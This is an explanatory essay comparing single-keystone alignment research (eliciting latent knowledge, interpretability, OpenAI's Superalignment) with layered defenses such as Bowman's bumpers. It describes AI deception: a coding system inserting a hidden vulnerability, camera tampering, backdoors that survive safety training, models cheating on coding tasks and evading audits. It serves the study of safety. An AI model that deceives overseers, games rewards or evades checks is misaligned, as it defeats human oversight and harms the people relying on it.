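# One main technique or many partial defenses: how AI alignment research should spread its effort

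## Two ways to spread research effort in AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing rules for every situation, and they find out how a system behaves afterwards, through tests and use. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, accordingly divides the work into "forward" alignment, which aims to train a system to behave as people want, and "backward" alignment, which aims to gather evidence about whether it does and to govern it based on that evidence.

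Researchers have many techniques for both jobs and disagree about how to divide their effort among them. Some would put most of it into one technique that might prevent many kinds of failure. Others would build several imperfect defenses, each catching some failures the others miss.

### How alignment can fail

Four kinds of failure come up again and again in the literature.

Developers may specify the wrong objective, so that a system scores well on the measure they chose without doing what they meant. Researchers call this specification gaming. For example, if the people who rate a chatbot's answers give higher marks to answers they already agree with, training on those marks can teach the chatbot to flatter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for systems that match highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks.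 It cites an experiment in which users told a model whether they liked an argument and asked for its comments. The model's verdict agreed with theirs 80% of the time.

The objective may also be right and the system may still learn a different goal, one that happened to bring good results in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that such a system stays competent in new situations and turns its competence to the wrong end. The DeepMind plan has an example: a coding system earns rewards when its developers accept its proposed changes, and it learns to get changes accepted instead of learning to write good code. Both goals fit the training equally well. (The reward in this example is flawed too, since reviewers sometimes accept bad code. In practice the two failures can be hard to separate.)

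A third failure is deception, in which an AI whose aims differ from its developers' behaves well because it expects tests or correction. In the same scenario, the coding system wins its developers' trust, gains permissions, and then submits a change with a hidden vulnerability that lets it release code without review. Shah and colleagues (2025) called this the risk that concerned them most. They were unsure how likely it is, because it requires training to leave a system with an unwanted long-term goal. They had not yet observed this and judged it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

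Finally, the overseers may be unable to judge the work. A person grading a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, may not know whether the move is brilliant or a blunder. This failure contributes to the others, since an overseer who cannot tell good work from bad gives the wrong rewards and is less able to detect a deceptive system.

### The main techniques

The most familiar technique is training on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. It is now a standard step in building chatbots, partly because it also makes them more useful, but its results can be no better than the ratings.

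Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version, debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, in the hope that the judge will recognize flaws he or she would have missed.

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. Testers give the model tasks, tempt it or attack it, and record what it does. These methods are less reliable when a model can tell a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists this awareness among the tendencies that already make safety testing difficult in practice.

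Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to look for bad intent. The written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer, and a monitor who reads only the text cannot tell whether they match.

Interpretability research studies that computation directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer it. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into many components, each ideally meaningful on its own. Good enough interpretability could expose a system that passes every behavioral test by seeming aligned. Shah and colleagues (2025) listed this as a hope but wrote that the field was still far too young to achieve it.

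A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect one property. It can pick up information that the model does not or cannot put into words.

### One keystone or several layers

A keystone technique is one that, if it worked, would prevent or expose many different alignment failures. The range of those failures is its coverage. Coverage is separate from reliability, because a technique that would catch nearly all failures if it worked may still have a poor chance of working.

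DeepMind's idea of informed oversight is an example of very wide coverage. If overseers knew everything that a system "knew" when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output, they could rule out misalignment. The system could still cause accidental harm through side effects it did not know about. Shah and colleagues (2025) think the approach is tractable in principle but do not know whether it will work.

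Layered defense, or defense in depth, assumes that every protection will sometimes fail, so it combines several in such a way that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The usual illustration comes from *Human error*, a paper for doctors in which the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared the protections around a hazardous activity to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices include alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and pilots, and procedures. All have holes, which, unlike those in cheese, keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through.

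Reason mentions the Chernobyl reactor, whose operators switched off successive safety systems before the explosion. One group's decisions removed several slices there, which the Swiss cheese diagram doesn't usually show. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, points out that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That suits hospitals better than AI, where a human attacker or a deceptive system might search for the holes.

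Perneger also surveyed 85 health-care quality and safety professionals who said they knew the model well. When he asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, though both answers are consistent with the model. The percentages are rough because his respondents were volunteers, but there is a similar division among alignment researchers between improving the best defense and adding more defenses.

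*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers of defense: training that limits unwanted behavior, filters and similar safeguards around the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand whatever gets through. According to the report, every current technique is flawed, but the layers together could be much stronger than any one of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers increasingly combining safety training with filters on a model's inputs and outputs, though attackers still succeed at a high rate.

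The appeal of layers is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that 1,000 harmful acts reach a first layer that misses 10% of them. It lets 100 through. A second layer also misses 10%, and it is no worse at the acts that slipped past the first layer than at any others. It lets through 10 of the 100, so the two layers together miss 1%. Written out, the chance that layers A and B both miss is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

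If the failures are independent, the second factor is just B's ordinary miss rate. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the calculation to ten independent layers, each with a 10% chance of failure. All ten fail together once in ten billion times, whereas a single technique ten times as reliable as any one of them fails once in a hundred. But if the ten layers always fail on the same cases, the stack fails 10% of the time, the same as a single layer. The benefit of combining real layers therefore depends on how much their failures overlap (correlated failure).

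The multiplication also assumes that the layers guard against the same threat. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives a biosecurity example where they don't. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop someone from building a pathogen, and health agencies can watch for diseases that jump from animals to people. Neither measure backs up the other, so a gap in either one is enough for disaster. If each measure misses 10% of its own threat, and each threat arises once, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. Two independent layers against a single threat would let it through 1% of the time. With five techniques, each facing a separate threat, something gets through about 41% of the time, while five independent layers against one threat all fail together once in 100,000 times.

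A long list of alignment techniques may provide very little backup if each one addresses a different failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) matches training on human feedback to wrongly specified rewards, and interpretability to misgeneralized goals. A laboratory that used each technique only for its own failure would have just one defense against each. DeepMind's plan for misalignment tries to train an aligned model and backs this up with monitoring and access limits, which should contain the damage if the training fails.

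### What to research and what to deploy

The arithmetic above applies to protections already in use. It does not settle how researchers should spend their time. A research portfolio is how a field or laboratory divides its effort among techniques, and it can differ from the set of protections deployed. A field can study five approaches, find that four fail, and deploy one. It can also study mainly one approach and still deploy several, because older protections such as filters and access controls remain available.

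Shah and colleagues (2025) mostly separate defenses for deployment from research. Their lines of defense are for deployment, but they also call for research in areas such as interpretability, which had little to deploy yet. They think longer-term bets deserve some effort too, including formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a system will do. Casper and Mindermann, on the other hand, use the defense-in-depth model to organize a research agenda. Its four areas are assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society resilient. They made societal resilience a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention was not enough.

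People can easily talk past each other because what to install and how to spend a budget are different questions, as an exchange under OscarD's essay illustrates. A commenter, zeshen, wrote from experience that safety engineers do not treat defense in depth as a trade between many leaky layers and one good one. They hold that even a great barrier should have another behind it. OscarD answered that resources are limited, so somebody has to choose between a few strong layers and a larger number of weaker ones.

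The two questions are still connected. Dung and Mai argue that a technique whose failures differ from those of the existing protections should often get research priority, even over a technique that fails less but in the same places as those protections. On that view, the choice of research depends partly on which protections will be used together. It also depends on how much each additional researcher would contribute. OscarD gives diminishing returns as a reason to spread effort, comparing them to the way the thousandth nuclear warhead adds far less deterrence than the tenth, but also observes that a funder with only one researcher to assign may do better to keep that person on one layer.

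The dispute in alignment is mainly about how to divide research effort. One side would spend most of it on one main technique because of how much it would cover, and can still accept other protections around it. The other side expects that no technique will become dependable enough, so it wants many partial ones that fail in different ways. Dung and Mai take the second view and call the search for a single, extremely dependable technique the "unitary model" of AI safety. A third view is that neither plan will be adequate for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

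The two sides disagree on three questions. The first is whether one technique can be reliable enough to justify the bet. Interpretability has been a prominent candidate, but some of its researchers have grown doubtful, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who by 2025 described it as one layer of defense among several. The second is whether layers fail independently, especially against an AI that looks for their weak points. The third is when concentrated research achieves more than the same effort spread over many techniques, given that nobody knows beforehand which technique will work.

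## The case for concentrating on one technique

Supporters of one main technique usually begin with what different alignment failures have in common. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many failures share a cause: overseers cannot tell what an AI system knows or wants.
2. One technique could remove that cause.
3. Measures that leave the cause in place treat only its symptoms, and they will give out as AI becomes more capable.
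4. A focused effort could produce the technique before AI is powerful enough for a failure to be catastrophic.

If all four hold, most alignment researchers should work on that technique.

The idea of a shared cause fits three of the four kinds of failure described earlier: deception, wrongly learned goals, and work that overseers cannot judge. In each, overseers would do better if they had access to the system's goals or knowledge. Specification gaming fits less well, because developers can understand exactly what a chatbot is doing and still reward a poor measure.

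According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, researchers have no sure way to find out what their models believe, so they may be unable to recover something that a model knows and they don't.

If testers catch a model deceiving them and the laboratory trains the behavior away, nobody can know without seeing inside the model whether the training removed the deception or only made it harder to detect. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made this point in 2022 and applied it even to tools that let researchers see some parts of a model.

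### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, made an early version of the bet in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a diamond to explain the problem.

An AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and defensive machinery. The AI operates the machinery because the owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery. The AI contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the video the camera would show next. People rate such videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video the model would rate highest.

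Many of those action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or leave the camera showing a picture of the untouched room. The predicted videos look the same and get the same rating, so the search won't rule out tampering. But the predictor has to take the tampering into account to work out what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report it.

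An obvious approach is to add a "reporter," a part of the network that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened. But two different reporters would answer every easy question correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms, while the human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only in the hard cases, where the person is wrong, so training on easy cases does not favor the direct translator. If the people labeling the data make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces them.

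ARC searched for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would fail. One clear failure is enough to reject the method, however unlikely the situation. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they feared that a method suited to human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another.

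In one round the builder has a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would now give wrong answers in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would answer correctly in training but miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands. The builder can then give people AI assistants to teach them the missing physics. But ARC wanted a method that adds little computation to training, and teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Soon after the report, ARC invited outside proposals in *Prizes for ELK proposals*,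 which described the problem as unsolved in the worst case, with a counterexample to every strategy ARC had thought of.

ARC had several reasons for thinking that solving ELK would help with much else, and the main one concerns rewards. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that is trained to bake delicious cakes and eventually seizes power, forcing everyone to give its cakes top marks. They hoped to extract the knowledge such an AI would acquire without building an AI that cares about the marks. People could use that knowledge to predict the results of different actions, score the predicted futures, and train a safer system on the scores. To score a future, they would need to know ordinary facts about it, such as whether the people in it are alive or only appear to be. ELK is the problem of getting those facts out of an unfamiliar model, and Christiano and colleagues thought much of the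 plan's difficulty lay in this step.

They also saw a link with deception, because choosing the direct translator over the human simulator and preventing deception both require a training method that prefers an honest system to a dishonest one with the same score. The link is only a hope, and they acknowledged that the baking plan could still produce a system that behaves well in training and catastrophically afterwards.

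In the layered alternative, the owner could install many cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues agreed that independent sensors are a good idea, but they were not satisfied, because the arrangement might fail against a sophisticated enough system and because they disliked needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Neither reason shows that the sensors would fail. The first depends on how capable the AI is, and in the second they object to having an AI that searches for ways to fool its owner at all.

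ARC claimed that a solution would have wide but limited coverage. It would provide answers to plain factual questions, but it would not flag an advertisement chosen to change someone's values over five years, or settle what people should want.

In 2021 the three researchers hoped to have either significant progress or a clear sense of why the problem is hard by the end of 2022. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The problem is still open. In 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, used ELK as an example of an alignment task whose results people have trouble checking. ARC has changed its approach and now describes its work as centered on a "matching sampling principle." Roughly, ARC aims to estimate a network's average behavior from its internal structure, at least as well as one could by running it on many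 sample inputs. So far ARC has tested its methods on problems much simpler than the vault example, such as simple networks with random settings. A visitor who described the change in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) had found ELK convincing as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models.

### Hubinger's tech tree

In 2022, Hubinger described a route to the same kind of insight through interpretability. He called it a tech tree, a term from strategy games in which each technology a player acquires unlocks others. His tree has eight levels, and each depends on some of those below.

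The most important distinction in the case for concentrating on one technique is between understanding part of a model and being able to check all of it. A researcher can work out what one component does without learning about the rest. But to rule out deception, the researcher must show that there are no deceptive aims anywhere in the model, including aims that would affect its behavior only in situations testers cannot reproduce.

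The tree also separates tools that only inspect a model from tools that keep working after developers train on their results. If a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, developers can train the model until the tool no longer reports it. If the tool is fragile, the model may still care about gold coins in a way the tool misses.

Hubinger thought alignment would be solidly within reach once researchers could check a whole model for unwanted properties and use the results in training, even if the tools worked only on models that were not deceptive. Developers could then look for something that must come before deception, such as an ability to plan far ahead, and train it away early. He recognized that this check would miss a model that could become deceptive without that precursor. He expected it to be harder still to build tools that work on models already trying to evade them.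 A reliable way to tell whether a non-deceptive model knows some fact might also solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Other researchers questioned the order of the levels. One replied that checking a whole model would probably need a different approach from studying its parts, so progress at the bottom of the tree would do little to solve the hard problems above it. Another asked whether tools built for one type of network would work on whatever type was dominant five years later.

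### OpenAI's Superalignment team

ARC and Hubinger looked for a method of seeing into models, while OpenAI bet on a system that would find the methods. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes OpenAI's plan to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders, covers the same plan, in which a trustworthy automated researcher solves the rest of the problem. This researcher would cover many failures indirectly, by producing the techniques each one needed.

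The plan concentrated on one goal but used several methods. OpenAI intended to train the AI researcher with help from other AI systems, and to study how such training carries over to tasks that people cannot supervise. It would search the finished system for bad behavior and check its internals for signs of problems. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

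In July 2023, OpenAI announced the team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It gave them four years to solve the core technical problems and promised 20% of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and was optimistic that "a focused, concerted effort" would succeed.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 both leaders left, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for *Fortune* that the team never received anything close to that share. His half-dozen sources, all anonymous, said managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. One source added that nobody had clearly defined the pledge, which could have meant 5% a year for four years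 or almost nothing until the last year. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

The team never got the resources it was promised, so its fate is weak evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher is possible. But it is a reason to doubt that a focused effort will last long enough to succeed. The team depended on one company for its computing power and, according to Kahn's sources, on Sutskever for influence within that company. A field that concentrates its effort can likewise end up depending on a few sponsors.

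The idea of automating alignment research survived, but Anthropic's 2026 work on it targeted failures that public benchmarks already measure, including lying and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). One reason was safety, since an automated researcher's errors might go unnoticed on tasks that people cannot judge well. This choice leaves out problems like ELK, where the original plan most needed an automated researcher.

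### An "MRI" for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, presents interpretability as an answer to many of AI's risks at once, because he traces many of those risks to the opacity of the systems. He writes that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a little like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. He also applies the argument to misuse. Developers can put filters on a model, but at present they discover a jailbreak only by finding one that works. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

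Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would be likely to reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and much else. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. The scan has to stay independent of the training, because training a model directly on the results could teach it to look healthy, so he recommends great caution about doing this with finished products. Hubinger agrees with Amodei on how much interpretability would cover, but he hoped for tools strong enough to train on.

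The picture comes from sparse autoencoders and from tracing "circuits," groups of components that work together. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can watch its representation of Dallas activate one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million meaningful components in a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion, so the share found would be about 3% or less. They had also found only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected. This work is progress on Hubinger's lowest level, understanding the parts.

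An experiment at Anthropic came closer to testing a whole model. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Hubinger had recommended this kind of game to push researchers toward checking whole models. However, the teams knew there was a flaw to find, and finding it is easier than showing that a model has no hidden flaw.

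Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would bet strongly on a true "MRI" for AI models only within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the tool might well come years after the systems it is meant to examine, and he proposes measures including export controls on chips to gain a year or two. As of October 2026, the target year is less than three months away, and some prominent researchers in the field, including Neel Nanda, no longer expect interpretability to become that reliable.

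In December 2025 a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, giving a personal opinion, still defended the larger ambition of a thorough mechanistic understanding of neural networks and stressed its value for debugging. Programmers can fix a faulty program much more easily if they can follow each step it takes than if they see only its output, and the same might hold for a misbehaving model.

A critic replied that no one could hold all the detail of such a model in mind, and that even an answer to one narrow question could be wrong unless the researcher had ruled out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The critic still wanted the field to pursue most of this work, because it might give researchers new ways to examine and control models and might still apply to very different future systems.

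### How strong a claim each author makes

People who support these bets make claims of different strength. The mildest is that the technique would cover most failures, or at least many. A stronger one is that other techniques need it, so any plan without it will probably fail. The strongest is that only this technique can lead to reliable safety.

Amodei mostly argues that interpretability has wide coverage. He describes how advances in it could help the world through the arrival of powerful AI, but adds in a footnote that it is not the only way to reduce risk. He comes closer to claiming that other techniques need interpretability when he describes it as an independent check on training, since training alone could produce a model that only appears aligned. The OpenAI researcher's argument about debugging also supports coverage, because a debugger helps with many kinds of fault.

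Christiano and colleagues also claim wide coverage for their approach. They argue that other approaches need it in the worst case, because debate and similar oversight methods would leave ELK unsolved even if everything else about them worked. They allow that ELK might be easy in practice, or that weaker AI systems might get people through safely. They want many more people to work on the problem, but describe their approach as an important part of a research portfolio.

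Hubinger is the clearest example of a researcher who thinks other techniques depend on the one he favors, transparency tools. He could imagine feeling optimistic about humanity's chances only in worlds where these tools are powerful. He argued that without them, developers can't see how training changes a model's internal structure, so they have to get that structure right on the first try. He called transparency the "least replaceable necessary condition," but he also expected other things to be necessary, such as persuading the leading developers to use the tools and knowing what kind of model to aim for.

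OpenAI's position is harder to classify. It wrote that existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that breakthroughs were necessary, but it did not claim that an automated researcher was the only way to achieve them. It also expected many other teams to contribute.

None of these authors argues that the favored technique is the only path, although critics often argue against that claim. Nanda, for example, wrote a 2025 post in response to Amodei's essay to refute the idea that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After reading the essay more closely, he added a correction and an apology, because Amodei had not explicitly gone that far. Nanda had once believed the strongest version of the idea himself, so he was criticizing a position that someone had held. Still, refuting the only-path claim does not refute most of what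 Amodei and Hubinger wrote.

### From wide coverage to concentrated effort

A technique with wide coverage is worth more if it succeeds, but whether most researchers should work on it also depends on how likely it is to succeed and how much its chances would improve with more work.

Suppose one technique would prevent 90% of catastrophic failures if it worked, but has only a 5% chance of working. Another would prevent 20% and has a 50% chance. On average, the first prevents 4.5% of failures and the second 10%. These figures are invented, and if the first technique had a 15% chance of working, it would prevent more on average than the second. Choosing between techniques therefore requires estimating their chances of success as well as the share of failures they would prevent. Christiano's 50% doesn't provide that chance, because it was his estimate that a worst-case solution exists, not that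 researchers will find it in time.

In these proposals, the features that give a technique its wide coverage also make it hard to develop. ARC's method would cover so much because it would have to work whatever form the AI's internal model took, and every strategy ARC tried failed to meet that requirement. The tools at the top of Hubinger's tree would cover much more than those at the bottom, but researchers have to work through most of the tree to reach them.

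A better reason to concentrate on one technique is that the others may depend on it. Safety might require good transparency tools, a clear idea of what to train for, and developers willing to use both. If the chances of achieving these are 10%, 80% and 80%, and are independent, the chance of achieving all three is 6.4%. Raising the 10% to 20% doubles the total to 12.8%, while raising one of the others from 80% to 90% brings it only to 7.2%. Hubinger reasoned similarly, since he thought transparency was the hardest condition to replace and the least likely to be met by default. The calculation fails if something else, such as a combination of tests, monitoring and access limits, could keep a system safe without a reliable view of its internals, because the 10% would then no longer cap the total.

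Finally, the case for concentrating on one technique depends on how useful the work is if it is never finished. Amodei writes that the race between interpretability and AI progress is not all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose problems. Hubinger thought that understanding the parts of a model, with no way of checking the whole, would do little directly to solve alignment, though it could speed up other alignment research. Christiano and colleagues expected even a failed search for a worst-case solution to show how far methods such as debate can be trusted. If Amodei is right, a laboratory can put a lot of effort into interpretability with little risk of wasting it. On Hubinger's view, the case for concentrating depends heavily on whether researchers can reach the most advanced stages of interpretability in time, because most of the direct benefit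 comes there.

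## The case for many partial defenses

Hubinger's approach would bring most of its benefit once it is finished, and people who favor many partial defenses plan for the possibility that researchers won't finish in time. They argue that no technique available today is dependable enough to rely on alone, but that several imperfect ones can be dependable together if they fail on different cases. Because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, they think researchers should prepare for both an easy problem and a hard one. Laboratories can also test and improve each defense on current models without waiting for a breakthrough. Supporters of this approach conclude that the field should spread its research across many techniques and that developers should install several protections at once.

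### Why one technique seems too little

Dung and Mai defend the first claim by citing the record so far. Developers have made massive efforts to stop jailbreaks, yet some jailbreaks still work. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and others gave a model a "backdoor," a hidden rule that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, including training on human feedback, did not reliably remove the backdoor, even when combined. The result also counts against layering defenses carelessly, because all three methods work by correcting a model's outputs and all three failed on the same problem.

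The failures of today's methods may reveal little about a future keystone technique, but Dung and Mai have a second argument that applies to any method. People write the safety code and physical machines run it, and both make mistakes, so no technique can be arbitrarily reliable. Even mathematical proof does not fully remove this risk. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) cite a peer-reviewed proof that four colors are enough for any map, which went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw.

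It is also hard to measure how reliable a technique is. If a method makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that one technique fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing that a layer fails less than once in 100 cases takes only about 300, and two such layers would together reach one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But to check independence, testers must try the second layer on cases that the first one missed. If the first misses 1%, they need about 30,000 cases to collect 300 misses. Layers are therefore easier to verify only if testers can assume independence or find a quicker way to produce the hard cases, such as paying experts to attack the first layer.

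### Early versions of the layered view

The layered view is as old as its rival. Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors published their paper in September 2021, three months before ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge. They divided safety research into four problems. "Robustness" means building models that withstand attacks and rare events, and "monitoring" means detecting misuse, malfunctions and hidden abilities. "Alignment", which they used more narrowly than most researchers do now, means giving models objectives that reflect human values. "Systemic safety" concerns a model's surroundings, such as the security of the software it runs on.

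Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that safety requires research on all four areas. Even if researchers gave a system exactly the right objective, a rare event could still lead it to pursue a wrong goal, and attackers could still break into the software around it. The paper includes a drawing of Swiss cheese in which the slices are areas of research, though they called the picture highly simplified.

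Some of those slices guard against different hazards, so they do little to back one another up. Others overlap. For example, a system might learn to win approval by deceiving the people who rate it. Researchers can make the scoring harder to fool, and if the system fools it anyway, a detector that looks for unusual behavior may notice the deception. In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside again argued for a broad research effort in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*.

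Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a different reason for spreading effort: nobody knows how hard the problem is. It describes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as training on human feedback and Constitutional AI (in which a model learns from AI feedback guided by written principles) are already mostly enough. In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system more capable than they are, so they must not build one.

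Anthropic wanted its research to produce better ways to make AI safe and better ways to measure how safe it is. Both would be useful in every scenario. If alignment is easy, the safety methods help developers train useful systems, and the measurements confirm that these systems are safe. If alignment is impossible, the failure of the safety methods is a warning, and the measurements provide evidence for persuading governments and companies to stop. Anthropic concentrated on the intermediate scenarios because it expected research to make the most difference there. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

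Anthropic called this a portfolio approach, but a portfolio need not divide effort equally. The company described mechanistic interpretability as a "big, risky bet" and thought it might be the best hope if alignment proved moderately hard. Its research program could thus include a candidate for the main technique, along with other work in case that candidate failed.

Anthropic also argued for constant experiments on current models, because it believed that researchers who plan without them can easily prepare for problems that never arise and miss ones that do. This argument favors work on defenses that a laboratory can build and attack today over work on a problem like ARC's vault. But success on today's models may not carry over to later ones, and Anthropic thought many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.

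### Bowman's bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, turns the layered view into a procedure. Bowman wants developers to accept that an attempt to align a model may go wrong, and to build many ways of noticing and correcting the error. He compares these to the bumpers on a bowling lane, which keep a child's first ball heading toward the pins when it would otherwise almost certainly go into the gutter.

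He means "early AGI," systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Laboratories would probably give these systems the first large alignment projects that AI carries out by itself. A misaligned system could sabotage that research or hide its capabilities.

The developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text. They train it to be helpful, harmless and honest with ordinary methods, and at several points during the training they audit it in many ways at once:

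- Interpretability researchers search its internal activity for signs of aims that its behavior does not reveal.
- Red-teamers, who are testers playing the part of an attacker, manipulate its inputs and offer it staged opportunities to misbehave.
- Testers prompt it outside the usual exchange between a user and an assistant, because it may disclose things in another role that it would not disclose as an assistant.

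If the model writes out its reasoning in a readable form, that helps with several of these checks.

If a check finds a warning sign, such as a model that tampers with its own rewards or pretends during training to share its developers' aims, the developers look for the cause. A quick fix might only mask the first symptoms, as Hubinger also feared. The developers can read the training logs, search the data, test earlier saved versions of the model and run small experiments. The remedy may be as simple as redesigning one automatically graded task or removing a batch of badly labeled examples. They then rewind the training as far as necessary and try again.

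Some warnings also give reason to doubt the checks themselves. If a model misbehaves in a staged test while interpretability tools show nothing wrong, it may be evading those tools, so the developers can't just retrain it and carry on as before.

Otherwise they repeat the cycle until the model appears well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment seems out of reach. They keep monitoring the model after release, and a serious warning sends them back to looking for a cause. Anthropic had already done something similar on a small scale. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found the model cheating on coding tasks, and it changed the training in ways that reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

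Bowman has two reasons to expect the cycle to end with an aligned model. First, ordinary training already comes fairly close. Companies had released their models widely without discovering any deep conflict with their intentions, and the failures they did find usually came from understandable mistakes in training. Second, a dangerous model would have to get past every check at once. It would have to act on a harmful intention that never showed in its internal activity or written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from the many staged ones, while people regularly inspected its work. He thinks no single check would be robust enough to rely on, but about six, each built to a high standard, should be enough.

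An example with invented figures shows how much the first reason matters. Suppose half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, and the checks miss 5% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 aligned models and 25 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes is misaligned about 5% of the time. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the same checks pass 100 aligned models and 45 misaligned ones, and a model that passes is misaligned 31% of the time. A laboratory can get a clue to which case it is in from the number of attempts it needs to get a passing model, which averages about two in the first case and seven in the second.

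The figures hold only if the checks stay equally good, but repeated use may make them less effective. Every time developers reject one version and train another, they slightly favor models whose problems the checks happen to miss. Bowman thinks that a laboratory with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat the cycle thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three checks and bad luck, a few repetitions could be too many.

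His evidence that people can detect misalignment is weaker than his description of the obstacles a deceptive model would face. He reports essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught, but a model that fooled every test would have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's auditing experiment, in which teams searched for a planted flaw, is better evidence, though he grants that the conditions were relatively favorable. He proposes a harder trial in which researchers who know all the checks build a misaligned model designed to survive them. If they succeed, the developers learn of a gap to fix, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

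The argument covers only systems near the level of human experts. Bowman expects both of its assumptions to weaken once AI reasons much better than people, because existing training methods may stop working and a model may find ways around the checks that no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then the earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment team had the same hope but expected to need breakthroughs first, whereas Bowman thinks existing techniques may be enough if developers can catch their mistakes.

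### Layers in the laboratories

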